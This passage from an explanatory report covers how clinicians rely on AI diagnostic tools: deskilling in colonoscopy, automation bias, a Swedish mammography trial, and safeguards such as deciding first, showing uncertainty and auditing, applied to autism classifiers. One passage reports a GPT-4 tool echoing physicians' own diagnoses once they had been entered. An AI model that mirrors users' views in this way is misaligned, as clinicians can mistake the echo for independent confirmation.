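Long-term use of software might also weaken the skills clinicians need to notice its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 22.4% of the 648 afterwards.

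The study was observational, and the patients differed before and after. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and other factors, but Zhou thinks unmeasured differences probably remain. Zhou also notes that the study does not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The study counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

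| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first period and the last, though some of the inexperienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations after the AI was removed. The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary.

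A doctor who uses AI during a colonoscopy still performs the whole examination. But if a scan allowed an autism clinic to skip behavioural assessments, its staff would get less practice at them, and its trainees might never see enough children to learn how to do them.

### When clinicians ignore good advice

Clinicians can also give software too little weight. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 physicians to work through written cases and gave some of the physicians access to the AI model GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. On its own, the model scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Many physicians with access must therefore have failed to use good advice.

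People also vary widely in how readily they follow software. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations. It contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgement and followed correct advice more than wrong advice.

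Clinicians can benefit from software that sometimes misleads them, if it is accurate enough. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. They corrected 477 diagnoses that they had got wrong without it. The AI was wrong 120 times, and its errors led pathologists to change 12 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

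These pathologists were not especially good at rejecting the AI's wrong diagnoses. In at least 81 of the 120 cases the AI got wrong, they had also been wrong without it. Its errors could therefore have turned at most 39 correct diagnoses into wrong ones, and they did so in 12 cases. The AI helped overall because it was wrong only 2% of the time. Autism classifiers tested on scans from new sites are usually wrong about a third of the time, so clinicians who followed them as readily would often be misled.

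### AI support that helped in ordinary screening

Experiments with planted errors show what bad advice can do, but testing whether a system helps when errors occur at their natural rate requires a trial in ordinary practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. In the other group, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

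Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In interim results, AI had cut reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI was not substantially worse on this measure.

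The Swedish trial's results are compatible with the experiment by Taib and colleagues, who chose their cases so that the AI had missed 14 of 40 cancers. Any automation bias in the trial is already included in its results, so it is good evidence that AI support can work despite the bias. It is less reassuring about autism, where mistakes are harder to spot.

Such a benefit is not guaranteed. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane recalls that US clinics widely adopted an older technology, computer-aided detection for mammograms, and insurers paid for it. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

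### Which safeguards work

Clinics need more specific safeguards than putting a clinician in charge, because the clinician may not catch the software's mistakes. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies have raised doubts about whether people and AI reliably correct each other.

#### Deciding before seeing the result

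Pesapane advises radiologists to interpret a scan themselves before opening the AI's reading, and calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) supports this advice, reporting that over-reliance on AI falls when people must decide before they see its recommendation.

A randomised trial with 70 US physicians suggests that whether clinicians should answer before or after seeing the AI's answer depends on the software. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested a customised version of GPT-4 on written cases. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's answer, and 85% when they saw the AI's answer first. The overall difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's answer first did significantly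 better on final diagnoses and next steps.

The AI alone scored close to 90%, so following it was usually a good idea. But when a brain classifier is less accurate than the clinician, it is safer for the clinician to decide first. The clinician could write down a probability before opening the result, then use the likelihood ratio to calculate how much to change it. This would also show when someone had moved from 50% to 90% on weak evidence.

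The software should not receive the clinician's opinion before it suggests a diagnosis either. When the physicians entered their three diagnoses first, the AI's list included all three in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI produced its list first. Clinicians can mistake such agreement for independent confirmation. A classifier that receives only a scan avoids this problem.

#### Showing uncertainty

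A probability from diagnostic software is useful only if it applies to the child being tested. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of autistic people and controls gives a child an 80% probability of autism. That result multiplies the odds of autism by four, from even to 4 to 1. In a clinic where only 20% of referred children are autistic, the odds start at 1 to 4, so the same result raises them only to even, a probability of 50%. A clinician who simply took the reported 80% at face value would therefore rely on it too much.

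Another option is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong, much as Canvas Dx declines to answer in unclear cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 US clinicians making treatment decisions about patients with breathing failure. Inaccurate predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy, and withholding those predictions restored it overall. But when predictions were withheld, clinicians left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did when working without AI.

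Some clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI result as a sign that nothing was wrong. The effect appeared only in clinicians who had not used AI before. An autism test that gives no result should therefore state clearly that this does not rule out autism.

#### Explaining the result

Explanations have a poor record as a remedy, despite their popularity. In the US study of breathing failure, some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used. When the model was biased, seeing these areas improved their accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the highlighted areas showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

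*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. ADIS comes closer to meeting that condition because a clinician can read each underlined sentence, whereas a map of important brain regions is far harder to check. Even so, the trainees using ADIS got every case wrong when ADIS was wrong.

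#### Training clinicians

Training has not eliminated the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

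The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. The drop was probably larger on the three flawed cases alone, since the average includes three cases with good advice. Every participant had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether training reduced the harm, only that considerable harm remained after it.

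#### Auditing the results

Pesapane recommends that radiologists write a brief note each time they overrule the AI or change their own reading to match it, to build a record of where it fails on their own patients. An autism clinic could do the same, recording the clinician's first judgement, the software's result and the final diagnosis. If clinicians nearly always changed their minds to match a test with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, the clinic would know they were relying on it too much.

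Such a record can't show whether the clinician or the software was right, because the software may have influenced the final diagnosis. To check this, the clinic would need a second team to assess a random sample of children without seeing the software's result. The sample should include children whom the software cleared, because otherwise nobody would look for diagnoses it missed. With 100 children and 70% agreement between the software and the second team, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. That is enough to reveal a classifier that performs far worse than advertised, but detecting a small decline after a software update would take several hundred assessments.
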